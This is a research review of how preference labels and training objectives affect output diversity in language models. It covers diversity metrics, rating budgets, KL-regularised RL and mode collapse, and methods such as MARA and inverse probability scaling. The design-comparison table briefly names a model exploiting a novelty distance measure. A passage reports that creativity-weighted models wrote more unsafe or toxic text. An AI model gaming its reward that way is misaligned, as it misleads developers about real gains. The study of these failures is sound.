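*Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 embedding-based measures on collections that differed in the number of categories, how evenly items were spread among them, or how far apart the categories were. Average distance did fairly well on simulated data, but its correlation with the correct ordering fell by about half on sentences from Wikipedia. Graph Entropy, which summarises a network built from the embeddings, did best overall. No measure responded to only one of the three properties, and results varied with the embedding model. Each collection had 10,000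 items, so the ranking of measures may not hold for a set of ten stories.

Average distance is more useful for comparing two responses. In a small study by Jain and colleagues, embedding distance correlated at 0.78 with people's "same" or "different" labels. The correlation was 0.60 for the NoveltyBench classifier and 0.90 to 0.94 for model judges given a definition for the type of task.

**The Vendi score.** *The Vendi Score* (2022) proposes a measure of the effective number of dissimilar items in a set. To compute it, put the similarities between all n responses in a table, divide by n, and find the table's eigenvalues λ, which sum to one. The score is

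exp(−Σ λ log λ)

For three puns and a cold-brew joke, the eigenvalues are 0.75, 0.25 and two zeros, which give a score of 1.75. Doubling the number of equally common, unrelated ideas doubles the score.

*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) adds a setting, q, that controls how much rare items count. The same set scores 1.87 at q = 0.5 and 1.33 at infinite q, where the score is most sensitive to duplicates. The paper recommends a low q for measuring diversity, alongside a separate measure of quality.

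The score is accurate only if the similarities are. If an embedding model gives every pair of different coffee jokes a similarity of 0.8 because they share a subject, four different jokes score 1.8 instead of 4. Developers should also score sets of known copies and sets written by different people, to see what low and high scores look like.

**Coverage** misses any good kind of answer that nobody thought to list. Having a person read the responses in an "other" category reduces this problem. Coverage also depends on the size of the set and magnifies some classification errors. If a classifier wrongly assigns 5% of responses to a kind that is absent from the set, about 19% of sets of four will appear to include it.

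**Diversity among acceptable responses.** Random text can score misleadingly high on the first three measures. Zhang, Peng and Bollegala found that low-quality sets scored higher on diversity measures, on average, than good ones. With sentences from GPT-4-turbo, one version of the Vendi score averaged 2.01 for ordinary sets and 2.63 for sets of nonsensical sentences.

Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, counted only acceptable responses. They had models write 32 programs for each of 108 loosely specified tasks. They accepted a program if it ran without errors and returned an answer on every test, and treated two programs as the same if their answers always matched. Base models looked more varied than preference-tuned ones when judged only by embeddings. Taking acceptability into account reversed the result, because base models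 wrote so many broken programs. Among acceptable programs, preference-tuned models produced more duplicates than models fine-tuned only on example answers.

A pilot should therefore report both the share of responses that pass the quality floor and the number of distinct ideas in an equal number of passing responses from each model. Counting distinct ideas is also safer than using the paper's other formula, which averages over pairs. As printed, that formula counts a working program and a broken one as different, so a set of 16 copies of one working program and 16 broken programs would score 0.52 out of 1.

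### Blind human comparison

None of these measures shows whether people like the results. Raters who did not label the training data should compare the two models' responses without knowing which model wrote them. They should compare single responses in one task, to test quality, and sets of responses in another, to test whether people want the added variety.

Each response should be randomly assigned to a side. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) reports that annotators favoured the second response by 5.1 percentage points, although stronger models may have written more of those responses. *PlaylistEval* (2026), which collected preferences about long videos, reports no such effect in people.

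If the true win rate is 55%, a developer needs about 780 independent judgements to have an 80% chance of distinguishing it from 50%. If the true rate is 60%, about 200 are enough.

### Checking the labels before training

The pilot can also test whether the labels favour typical text less, by refitting α, the weight on typicality, as Zhang and colleagues did on HelpSteer. The refit needs pairs that a separate panel rated equally good.

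The old and new designs use different candidate responses, so raters should judge a shared set of pairs under each design's instructions. Careless answers can also lower this estimate, so a drop is an improvement only if raters still choose the better response as often as before in pairs where one is clearly better.

Labels from the question "Which is more original?" may well have a negative α, since original text is usually less predictable. The more important α is that of the score used in training, which combines originality with quality. If it is near zero, predictability no longer decides between equally good responses, but if it is clearly negative, the score favours odd ones. Repeating the test on the reward model's scores shows whether the model has learned a bias that was weak in the labels.

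### What $20,000 buys

Suppose raters earn $40 an hour and take three minutes per judgement. Each judgement costs $2, so $20,000 buys 10,000 of them. The developer could collect:

- one rating for each of 10,000 pairs, which covers the most prompts;
- five ratings for each of 2,000 items, which gives more reliable labels;
- 25 ratings for each of 400 items, which shows how opinion divides.

An expert judgement that takes ten minutes costs $16.67 at $100 an hour. The same $20,000 therefore buys 1,200 expert judgements, enough for three experts to judge each of 400 pairs.

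These rates and times are illustrative, but the hourly rates are plausible. Community Alignment paid $28 to $90 an hour, depending on country and education. *PlaylistEval* paid an average of $8.23 on Amazon Mechanical Turk, and *JudgmentBench* (2026) reports typical rates of $100 to $150 for specialists recruited alongside volunteers from law firms.

Rating time varies even more than pay. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) reports that raters took about 57 seconds to judge a conversation, plus roughly five minutes if they later explained their reasoning aloud. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), choosing between two long responses took 419 seconds, and also marking good and bad passages added only 36 seconds. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), experts paid $31 an hour needed 45 to 50 minutes to rank three long reports.

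| Task | Time | Judgements for $20,000 at $40 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Judging a conversation | 57 seconds | 31,600 |
| Illustrative judgement | 3 minutes | 10,000 |
| Judging a conversation and explaining why aloud | about 5.8 minutes | 5,200 |
| Choosing between two long responses | 7.0 minutes | 4,300 |
| Choosing and marking passages | 7.6 minutes | 4,000 |
| Ranking three long reports | 45–50 minutes | 630 |
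| Ranking them and scoring separate attributes | 90 minutes | 330 |

Marking passages is cheap because raters have already done the reading.

Whether comparisons are faster than ratings depends on what is being judged. *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments* (2026) reports 10.7 seconds for a comparison of paintings and 27.3 seconds for a rating. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) reports no significant difference for captions, where reading took up much of the time. Stories are probably more like captions than paintings, so a developer should time twenty raters before setting a budget.

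Part of the budget also pays for work that produces no usable labels. Each Community Alignment annotator first completed ten training tasks, and 9.4% of the training tasks were attention tests in which only one response was relevant to the prompt. The researchers removed more than 350 people for repeated failures. If training, checks and discarded work take a fifth of the budget, money that would have paid for 10,000 judgements pays for only 8,000.

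Before those losses, a pilot with two designs at $2 per judgement might divide the money like this:

- $12,000 for 3,000 training labels under each design;
- $4,000 for 200 shared pairs, with five raters under each set of instructions;
- $1,600 for 800 blind comparisons of single responses;
- $2,400 for 300 blind comparisons of sets, at 12 minutes each.

Three thousand labels is fewer than the roughly 4,000 pairs that trained the screenwriters' reward model. The shared pairs could detect only a large change in typicality bias. At best, the smallest fall they could detect in how often raters choose the more typical of two equally good responses is from 59% to about 53%. Candidate generation, computing and platform fees are extra.

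### Comparing the designs

The costs in this table are relative to ordinary pairs with one rater each. The failures listed are the most likely ones given the evidence so far, but nobody has counted how often each occurs.

| Design | What it can recover | Extra cost | Most likely failure | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates written together | Kinds of answer the model can write but seldom does | Very little | Answers that are different but worse | More candidates fail the quality floor |
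| Base-model or human candidates | Ideas outside the assistants' shared habits | Screening, or writers' pay | Raters reject clumsy wording along with the idea | These candidates nearly always lose, and raters mention fluency |
| Judgements of sets | A preference for variety itself | Two to four times the reading | Raters judge layout instead of ideas | Choices change when the layouts match |
| Separate originality and quality scores | Originality that an overall verdict hides | About twice the judgements | One impression affects both scores | Scores correlate much more when the same person gives both |
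| Several raters per response | A more reliable originality score | Two to ten times the ratings | The panel agrees on a shared bias | A panel with another background ranks the responses differently |
| Expert raters | Style and clichés that general readers overlook | About eight times as much per judgement | One school's taste replaces the old default | Responses to unrelated prompts share a new style |
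| Instructions that value originality | Unusual responses that raters would otherwise pass over | Almost none | Raters reward oddness | Strained or senseless responses win more often |
| Distributional labels | Minority preferences | Five to 25 ratings per item | Training still favours the majority's choice | Raters split 60/40 but the model's outputs split 98/2 |
| Novelty bonus | Rare but acceptable answers | Computing and tuning | The model exploits the distance measure | The novelty score rises but people count no more ideas |

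Writing candidates together is the best first change for most collections because it costs little and the other labels depend on what raters see. Whether the gains last through later stages of training is a separate question.

### Matching the design to the task

For stories, the most useful labels are probably comparisons of originality between two stories of similar quality, made by a rotating panel of writers and keen readers. A user usually reads one story at a time, so judgements of whole sets matter less for training than for checking the result.

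When a model gives advice on contested questions, covering the main views matters more than being original. An opinion is not better because few people hold it, so a novelty bonus would reward the wrong thing. The candidate responses should express the main views people hold, and experts can check any factual claims before rating begins. Many raters from different backgrounds should then judge the responses, and the developer should keep the spread of their judgments. A small panel of experts should not decide which values the model's outputs favour.

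People looking for ideas usually want several at once, so judgements of whole sets are worth their cost. Raters can count the distinct, usable ideas in each set. A novelty bonus is also easier to justify here because users will discard the weaker suggestions. The quality floor should include feasibility.

Variety is unwanted when a question has one correct answer. Jain and colleagues found that higher temperatures and general requests for diversity produced about two different answers across five attempts at such a question. Their method first sorted the prompt by type of task, and three commercial models then gave one consistent answer. The sorting was right about 85% of the time for commercial models but only about 50% for open ones, so a person should check the labels before a developer uses them to decide which prompts should reward novelty. In preliminary experiments, Jain and colleagues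 also trained with a diversity reward from judges that used task-specific definitions, which let training discourage variety on prompts that didn't call for it.

Some questions fall between these cases. When eight people were asked to name the best car of 2023, each chose a different one, while GPT-4o repeatedly recommended the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid. Zhang, Diddee and colleagues point out that a user may want a consistent recommendation, even though different people would give different ones. They did not test what users want, but a collector could ask raters whether they would prefer one recommendation or several. For medical or legal questions, different wording or explanations may help, but the facts and safety advice should stay the same.

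## Whether better data is enough without a new training objective

Even if a pilot produces varied candidates and labels that don't favour typical text, how much of the range in the labels the trained model keeps depends on the training objective, the size of β, and how earlier training shaped the reference model.

### When all the good answers tie

The argument for changing only the data starts from the earlier formula for the best possible trained model. Without the typicality term, equally useful responses keep the reference model's proportions. If the reference model writes three equally good coffee jokes in the proportions 50, 30 and 20, the trained model does too, whatever the value of β. Bad jokes become rarer, and the good ones become more common in the same proportions.

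The right reward could even widen the range. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives an example in which the reward is positive for outputs that the reference model writes too seldom and negative for those it writes too often. The ordinary KL objective then recovers a target with two peaks exactly. In general, a developer who wants to turn the reference model's distribution p(y) into t(y) needs the reward

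r(y) = β × log( t(y) / p(y) )

so the objective can in principle produce any spread of responses that the reference model is able to write.

This reward is hard to get from raters. To turn probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% into equal thirds at β = 0.1, the third joke's reward must exceed the first's by 0.1 × ln(0.5/0.2) = 0.092, so 52.3% of raters must prefer the third joke to the first. At β = 0.05, 51.1% must prefer it. Raters know neither β nor the reference model's probabilities, so they can't aim for these rates, and measuring one pair's rate with a standard error of one percentage point takes about 2,500 votes. Even labels that happened to produce equal thirds would stop doing so if the developer changed β.

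### How small errors cause collapse

Exact ties are unlikely in practice. A reward gap of 0.2 means about 55% of raters prefer the higher-reward response. At β = 0.05, the same gap multiplies its odds by exp(0.2/0.05) = exp(4), or about 55. If the reference model writes two jokes with this reward gap equally often, the trained model splits between them 98% to 2%.

| Reward gap | Raters who prefer the leader | Odds multiplied by, at β = 0.5 | At β = 0.1 | At β = 0.05 |
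|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 51% | 1.1 | 1.6 | 2.7 |
| 0.2 | 55% | 1.5 | 7.4 | 55 |
| 0.4 | 60% | 2.2 | 55 | 2,980 |

The gap may be a slight real preference or an error. If two jokes truly tie, 100 votes on the pair give an estimated gap with a standard error of 0.2. Reward models learn from many pairs, which averages out errors about features that many responses share, but the data contain few jokes similar to an unusual one. Suppose a reference model writes 50 equally good jokes equally often, and the reward model's errors on them are independent with a standard deviation of 0.2. At β = 0.05, the joke with the most favorable error would typically make up more than half the outputs.

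Better data reduces these errors, but halving them takes about four times as many labels. Raising β to 0.5 requires no extra labels and shrinks the multiplier from 55 to 1.5, but the model would then write more bad jokes.

### Why the target often has one peak

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that developers should examine the distribution that maximises their objective before blaming the data or the training algorithm. In common settings, that distribution puts most of its probability on one kind of answer, so a model can collapse even with perfect optimisation and unlimited data.

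One cause is a weak penalty combined with unequal rewards, as in the table. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common, a reward gap of 0.1 makes one response more than 10^43 times as likely as another. The other cause applies when rewards are equal, as they often are for maths problems with a single correct result. If the reference model writes one correct solution 15 times as often as another, the best possible trained model does too, and lowering β doesn't change that ratio.

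Two good responses, A and B, end up equally likely only if

r(B) − r(A) = β × [ log p(A) − log p(B) ]

In one simulation, the common response had a reward of 0.75 and a log-probability of −4.05, and the rare one had 1.0 and −5.95. The target gives them equal probability when β = 0.25/1.90, or about 0.13. At higher β the common response is more likely, and at lower β the rare one is. Another pair of good responses would usually balance at a different β, so tuning β alone can't keep many kinds of answer likely. Reversing the direction of the KL penalty changes the shape of the target, but GX-Chen and colleagues show that it can still leave a single peak.

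Their remedy, mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), builds the balancing condition into the reward. It finds the responses that score above a threshold and takes the one that the reference model is most likely to write as an anchor. Each of the others then gets the reward

r(anchor) + β × [ log p(anchor) − log p(y) ]

This makes every passing response equally likely in the target, so each of the three jokes would have a probability of one third. Like the bonus in the section on rewards for being different, it rewards low probability under a frozen model, with the weight set to exactly β.

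GX-Chen and colleagues first trained a 3-billion-parameter model to answer either 1 or 2, with full reward for either answer. Under the ordinary objective, all but one run settled on a single answer. With MARA, many of the runs gave both answers about equally often. They then trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on real chatbot conversations, using a reward model for the scores, and tested it on creative questions.

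| Training | Distinct answers | Average embedding distance | Score from a second reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.01 | 0.220 | 1.17 |
| GRPO | 3.96 | 0.193 | 1.32 |
| MARA, usual KL penalty | 4.14 | 0.186 | 1.45 |
| MARA, reversed KL penalty | 4.62 | 0.193 | 1.60 |

The number of distinct answers has a standard error of about 0.25, so the gain with the usual penalty could be due to chance. Embedding distance fell under every kind of training. No people judged the answers. The threshold also matters a lot, because a response that the reward model wrongly passes becomes as likely as the best one. MARA keeps the KL objective, but its reward depends on the reference model's probabilities, which raters' labels do not contain.

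### Preference matching

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, show that the KL penalty distorts preferences even when the reward model represents them perfectly. At β = 1, the trained model keeps the earlier 60/40 split between two jokes if the reference model writes both equally often. But if the reference model writes joke A 90% of the time and only 40% of raters prefer it, A gets a weight of 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 and joke B gets 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06, so the trained model writes A 86% of the time. Such imbalances seem to be normal. When Xiao and colleagues sampled two responses to a prompt, the reference model often gave one of them nearly all of their combined probability, perhaps because the two differed in length.

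Preference matching removes the reference model from the objective and rewards the trained model for spreading its probability:

maximise: average of [ r(y) − log q(y) ]

The best solution is q(y) = exp(r(y)) / Z. For two jokes, this is the Bradley–Terry formula, so a 60/40 split among raters becomes a 60/40 split in the outputs. This match requires the weight on log q(y) to be exactly 1. Xiao and colleagues prove that no other penalty of this general kind has the same property, apart from adding terms that don't affect the solution.

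The reference model had also kept the text readable. A model with 1.3 billion parameters trained this way had a perplexity (a measure of how unpredictable its text is) of 2,344, compared with about 7 under the ordinary objective. Its vocabulary of 50,272 tokens allows about 10^47 strings of ten tokens, nearly all of them nonsense. Even if each nonsense string has a tiny probability, together they can be more probable than the sensible text.

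Xiao and colleagues therefore recommend a version that applies the new term only to responses that are likely enough under the reference model, and keeps an ordinary KL penalty for the rest. On Llama 2 7B at β = 1, it reduced the distance between the model's preferences and the reward model's from 2.23 to 1.57. The average response grew from 108 to 254 tokens, and perplexity rose from 4.82 to 5.64. Their measure of output variety fell from 1.05 to 0.79, even though the match with preferences improved. This version also gives the least help to responses that the reference model rarely produces, which matter most to someone collecting data for range.

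Stopping training early is an easier way to limit the distortion. It leaves the model somewhere between the reference model and the distorted target. Xiao and colleagues believe OpenAI has used this method.

### What earlier training has already removed

All these methods start from a reference model that may already have lost much of its range. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tracked when this loss happens in Olmo 3, an open family of 7-billion-parameter models with published checkpoints from every stage. They sampled 16 responses to each prompt across 15 tasks and measured the average distance between the responses' embeddings. The Think models learn to reason at length before answering, while the Instruct models answer directly. The table gives changes as percentages of the base model's diversity.

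| Line of models | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

A third group of models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning and kept 93% of the diversity on average.

DPO removed about a tenth of the Think models' remaining diversity, compared with more than a third for Instruct, because the Think models had little diversity left before DPO. A study that examined only the preference stage of the Think models might wrongly conclude that preference data is harmless.

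Comparing the two lines does not isolate the effect of the dataset, because fine-tuning for Instruct began from the fine-tuned Think model. Think's examples came from two other models, while Instruct's came from a wider mix. On the typical task, this second round of fine-tuning restored 40% of the diversity that the first had removed. This suggests that outside text may help restore range, although retraining a collapsed model may have effects of its own.

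Some of the lost diversity came from wrong answers and was not worth keeping. For tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues calculated how much of the loss remained when they counted only correct responses. The share was 83% for instructions with strict format rules, 57% to 64% for maths, 38% for one set of short programming problems, and less than 10% for another.

Stories have no correct answer, so the same calculation isn't possible. The Vendi score for 16 stories fell from 6.9 with the base model to about 2.6 with either finished model. But a model judge preferred the finished models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. The models that skipped fine-tuning and DPO kept nearly all their range but won only about half of their comparisons with the base model. A developer could separate useful from harmful loss of range by counting the distinct premises among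 stories that meet a minimum quality standard, before and after each training stage.

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that broader data may slow the loss of diversity without raising the level at which it stops, and that raising that level seems to require a change in the algorithm. Two lines of models that share an early stage are weak evidence for a fixed limit, especially since neither line used preference data designed to reward range. Both lines omitted the KL penalty during reinforcement learning, but diversity rose slightly in one and fell in the other, so omitting the penalty doesn't by itself determine the direction of change.

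The early loss matters to data collectors because candidates usually come from the fine-tuned model. If that model almost never writes a certain kind of story, raters will not see any, and reinforcement learning will have none to reward. Preference data therefore cannot restore such stories unless the candidates come from another source, such as a base model or people.

A model that rarely produces some kinds of output may still be able to produce them, so negatively correlated sampling is worth trying first. If those kinds still don't appear, adding outside examples to the fine-tuning data may work better than waiting for the preference stage. Karouzos and colleagues similarly advise developers who value diversity to draw fine-tuning examples from several models with different training.

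### The same creativity labels with and without extra weights

The nearest thing to a controlled test of data against objective is the work on Creative Preference Optimization by Ismayilzada and colleagues, who built the MuCE dataset. They started with Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, fine-tuned each on 5,275 highly rated responses from MuCE, and then trained on its preference pairs. One version of each model used plain DPO. The others used the same pairs but multiplied each pair's loss by

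λ_d × diversity + λ_n × novelty + λ_s × surprise + λ_q × quality

where all four scores describe the preferred response and run from 0 to 1:

- Diversity is its average embedding distance from the other preferred responses to the prompt.
- Novelty compares how far apart in meaning its words are with the same figure for those other responses. A difference in either direction counts, so a text whose words are unusually closely related also scores as novel.
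- Surprise is its perplexity under a 27-billion-parameter language model.
- Quality is a score from an existing reward model.

Setting some of the λ weights to zero produced models trained for one quality or several. When only the diversity weight is nonzero, the method is the same as Chung and colleagues', which weights each preference pair by the preferred response's deviation.

On automatic scores, plain DPO on the MuCE pairs already produced more novel, diverse and surprising text than GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, so choosing creativity data had a large effect even with the objective unchanged. Most of the weighted versions scored higher still. Each version did best on the score it was trained for, as expected, since the researchers used the same formulas for training and testing. Adding the quality weight raised quality but lowered the other scores. Of the weights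 they tried, 0.5 worked best for most scores, and higher weights brought little or no further gain.

In 320 blind comparisons of sentence endings, human raters preferred the model trained for novelty, diversity and surprise to all four baselines, including plain DPO and GPT-4o. A version that also weighted quality did slightly worse. The test covered only one task and four prompts. With five weighted models and four baselines, each pairing had about 16 comparisons, so even a model that won 12 of them could have a true win rate anywhere from about 48% to 93%. Raters also saw only the best four of each model's 16 responses to a prompt, chosen by a combined score for novelty, diversity, surprise and quality, so the results are weak evidence about a typical response and don't measure range.

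On NoveltyBench, the weighted models gave more distinct answers than any other model on the leaderboard at the time. But the model that had only been fine-tuned on highly rated responses scored highest on the benchmark's quality measure, and preference training lowered its score slightly.

Ismayilzada and colleagues noticed that the weighted models were more likely to write unsafe or toxic text, even when the prompt didn't ask for it, but they did not count how often this happened. The data may be responsible rather than the weights, because 424 of the training pairs came from MuCE's tests of malevolent creativity. Retraining without those pairs would help show which was the cause.

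These results don't establish that a new objective is necessary, because multiplying a pair's loss by a weight has the same average effect as changing how often the pair appears in the data. A pair with a weight of 0.8 counts as much as four copies of a pair with a weight of 0.2. A developer could get nearly the same result by copying pairs in proportion to their weights and running plain DPO. Diverse Preference Optimization likewise keeps the DPO loss and changes only the pairs. The experiment is therefore better evidence for choosing and weighting data carefully than for replacing the objective. It also doesn't address the problem of a small β.

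### Counting outcomes or naming the target

MARA and preference matching spread probability over texts, but readers care about ideas. Suppose a model can word the mugging pun in 100 acceptable ways and a cold-brew joke in 10. If every wording is equally likely, the pun still makes up 91% of the outputs.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, work with outcomes instead of texts. They argue that maximising average reward is itself the cause of collapse, because an outcome's update is multiplied by its current probability. Without a penalty, the log of the ratio between two outcomes' probabilities changes at the rate

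p(A) × a(A) − p(B) × a(B)

where a is the outcome's reward minus the current average. If a model writes two good jokes 50% and 30% of the time and a bad one 20% of the time, with rewards of 1, 1 and 0, the average is 0.8. The good jokes' updates are 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 and 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, so the commoner joke pulls ahead although both are equally good.

Sinha and colleagues overstate the case when they call collapse inevitable under this objective and say that a KL penalty only opposes it. If all three jokes were good, every advantage would be zero and nothing would drift. GX-Chen and colleagues showed that, with a KL penalty, the best solution keeps equally good outcomes in the reference model's proportions. But the penalty is weak when β is very small, so drift during training could add to the problems in the target.

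Their remedy, inverse probability scaling, divides each reward by the share of the sampled group that has the same outcome. If a group of eight has six mugging puns and two cold-brew jokes, all with a reward of 1, the scaled reward is 1/0.75 = 1.33 for each pun and 1/0.25 = 4 for each cold-brew joke. Training settles when each outcome's share is proportional to its reward, so the method needs rewards with a meaningful zero, which Bradley–Terry scores lack. Using exp(r) as the reward, where r is the Bradley–Terry score, would solve this, and for two jokes it would reproduce the raters' 60/40 split.

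Sinha and colleagues tested it on puzzles with a known, finite set of valid answers. Each figure is the share of those answers that one trained model found.

| Puzzle | GRPO | GRPO with inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs that fit the data | 16% | 44% |
| 3D structures that fit a view from above | 32% | 90% |
| Logical rules that fit observations | 10% | 61% |

These gains are much larger than MARA's on creative questions, but the task is easier to define because software can tell whether two answers are the same. The method also needs enough samples to estimate frequencies. On the causal puzzles, groups of four raised the share found to only 18%. For stories, a developer would need a classifier that groups responses by premise, perhaps trained on raters' sorting, and any mistakes in its grouping would become part of the reward. Nobody has tested the method on open-ended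 writing or with human labels.

*MaD-RL* (2026) describes using reinforcement learning to train a model towards a distribution that the developer specifies in advance. The tests used two maths datasets and one programming dataset, with either an even or a peaked target. Distance from the target ranges from 0 for a perfect match to 0.69 for no overlap. With rewards based on the usual KL divergence, the model finished within 0.05 of the target in every setting, while with another reward design it missed by as much as 0.22. So a model can learn a specified distribution, but how closely it matches depends on the reward. Jo's fine-tuning on survey answers has a similar aim but doesn't use reinforcement learning.

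The methods need different things from a data collector.

| Method | Spread it aims for | What the developer must supply |
|---|---|---|
| MARA | Equal shares for every text that passes | A reliable quality threshold |
| Preference matching | The raters' proportions | Accurate gaps in reward |
| Inverse probability scaling | Shares in proportion to reward | A way to tell outcomes apart |
| MaD-RL | Any stated distribution | The outcomes and their shares |

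A stated target seems best for advice on contested questions, where a collector can list the main views and survey people about them. Inverse probability scaling looks more promising for brainstorming because nobody has to list the ideas beforehand. Stories are hardest for all four, and a moderate β with varied candidates may be the safest choice until someone tests the alternatives on them.

### An experiment that would separate data from objective

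The existing studies change the labels or the training method, but none crosses human labels designed for range with an objective designed to keep it. A decisive experiment would train four models from the same fine-tuned checkpoint:

| | Ordinary KL objective | Changed objective |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary preference labels | Model 1 | Model 2 |
| Labels designed for originality and range | Model 3 | Model 4 |

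As in the earlier pilot, every version should use the same prompts and labelling budget. The candidate responses should also be the same, so that the labels differ only in what raters were asked and how the collector combined their answers. Testing should use the same temperature, response length and number of samples for each version. The same value of β can have different effects under different objectives, so the developer should train each model at several values of β and compare versions with equal average quality. Blind raters should judge that quality and count the distinct, acceptable ideas.

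If better data alone is enough, model 3 should keep about as many ideas as model 4, even when β is small. If the objective is the main obstacle, model 3 should lose range as β falls while models 2 and 4 keep theirs. The changed objective might also help only when the labels are good. Model 4 would then do well, but model 2 would not. Detecting this last pattern takes more data than comparing two models. If differences between models vary across prompts by about two ideas, as in the earlier pilot, a margin of error of about 0.3 ideas would require 300 prompts.

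Two more experiments would answer the questions that the Olmo 3 and MuCE studies leave open. Repeating the preference training from a checkpoint fine-tuned on more varied examples would show how much variety that stage can restore when the starting model's range is narrow. Training another model with plain DPO, on pairs duplicated in proportion to their creativity weights, would show whether weighting the loss has any effect that changing the data mix can't reproduce.
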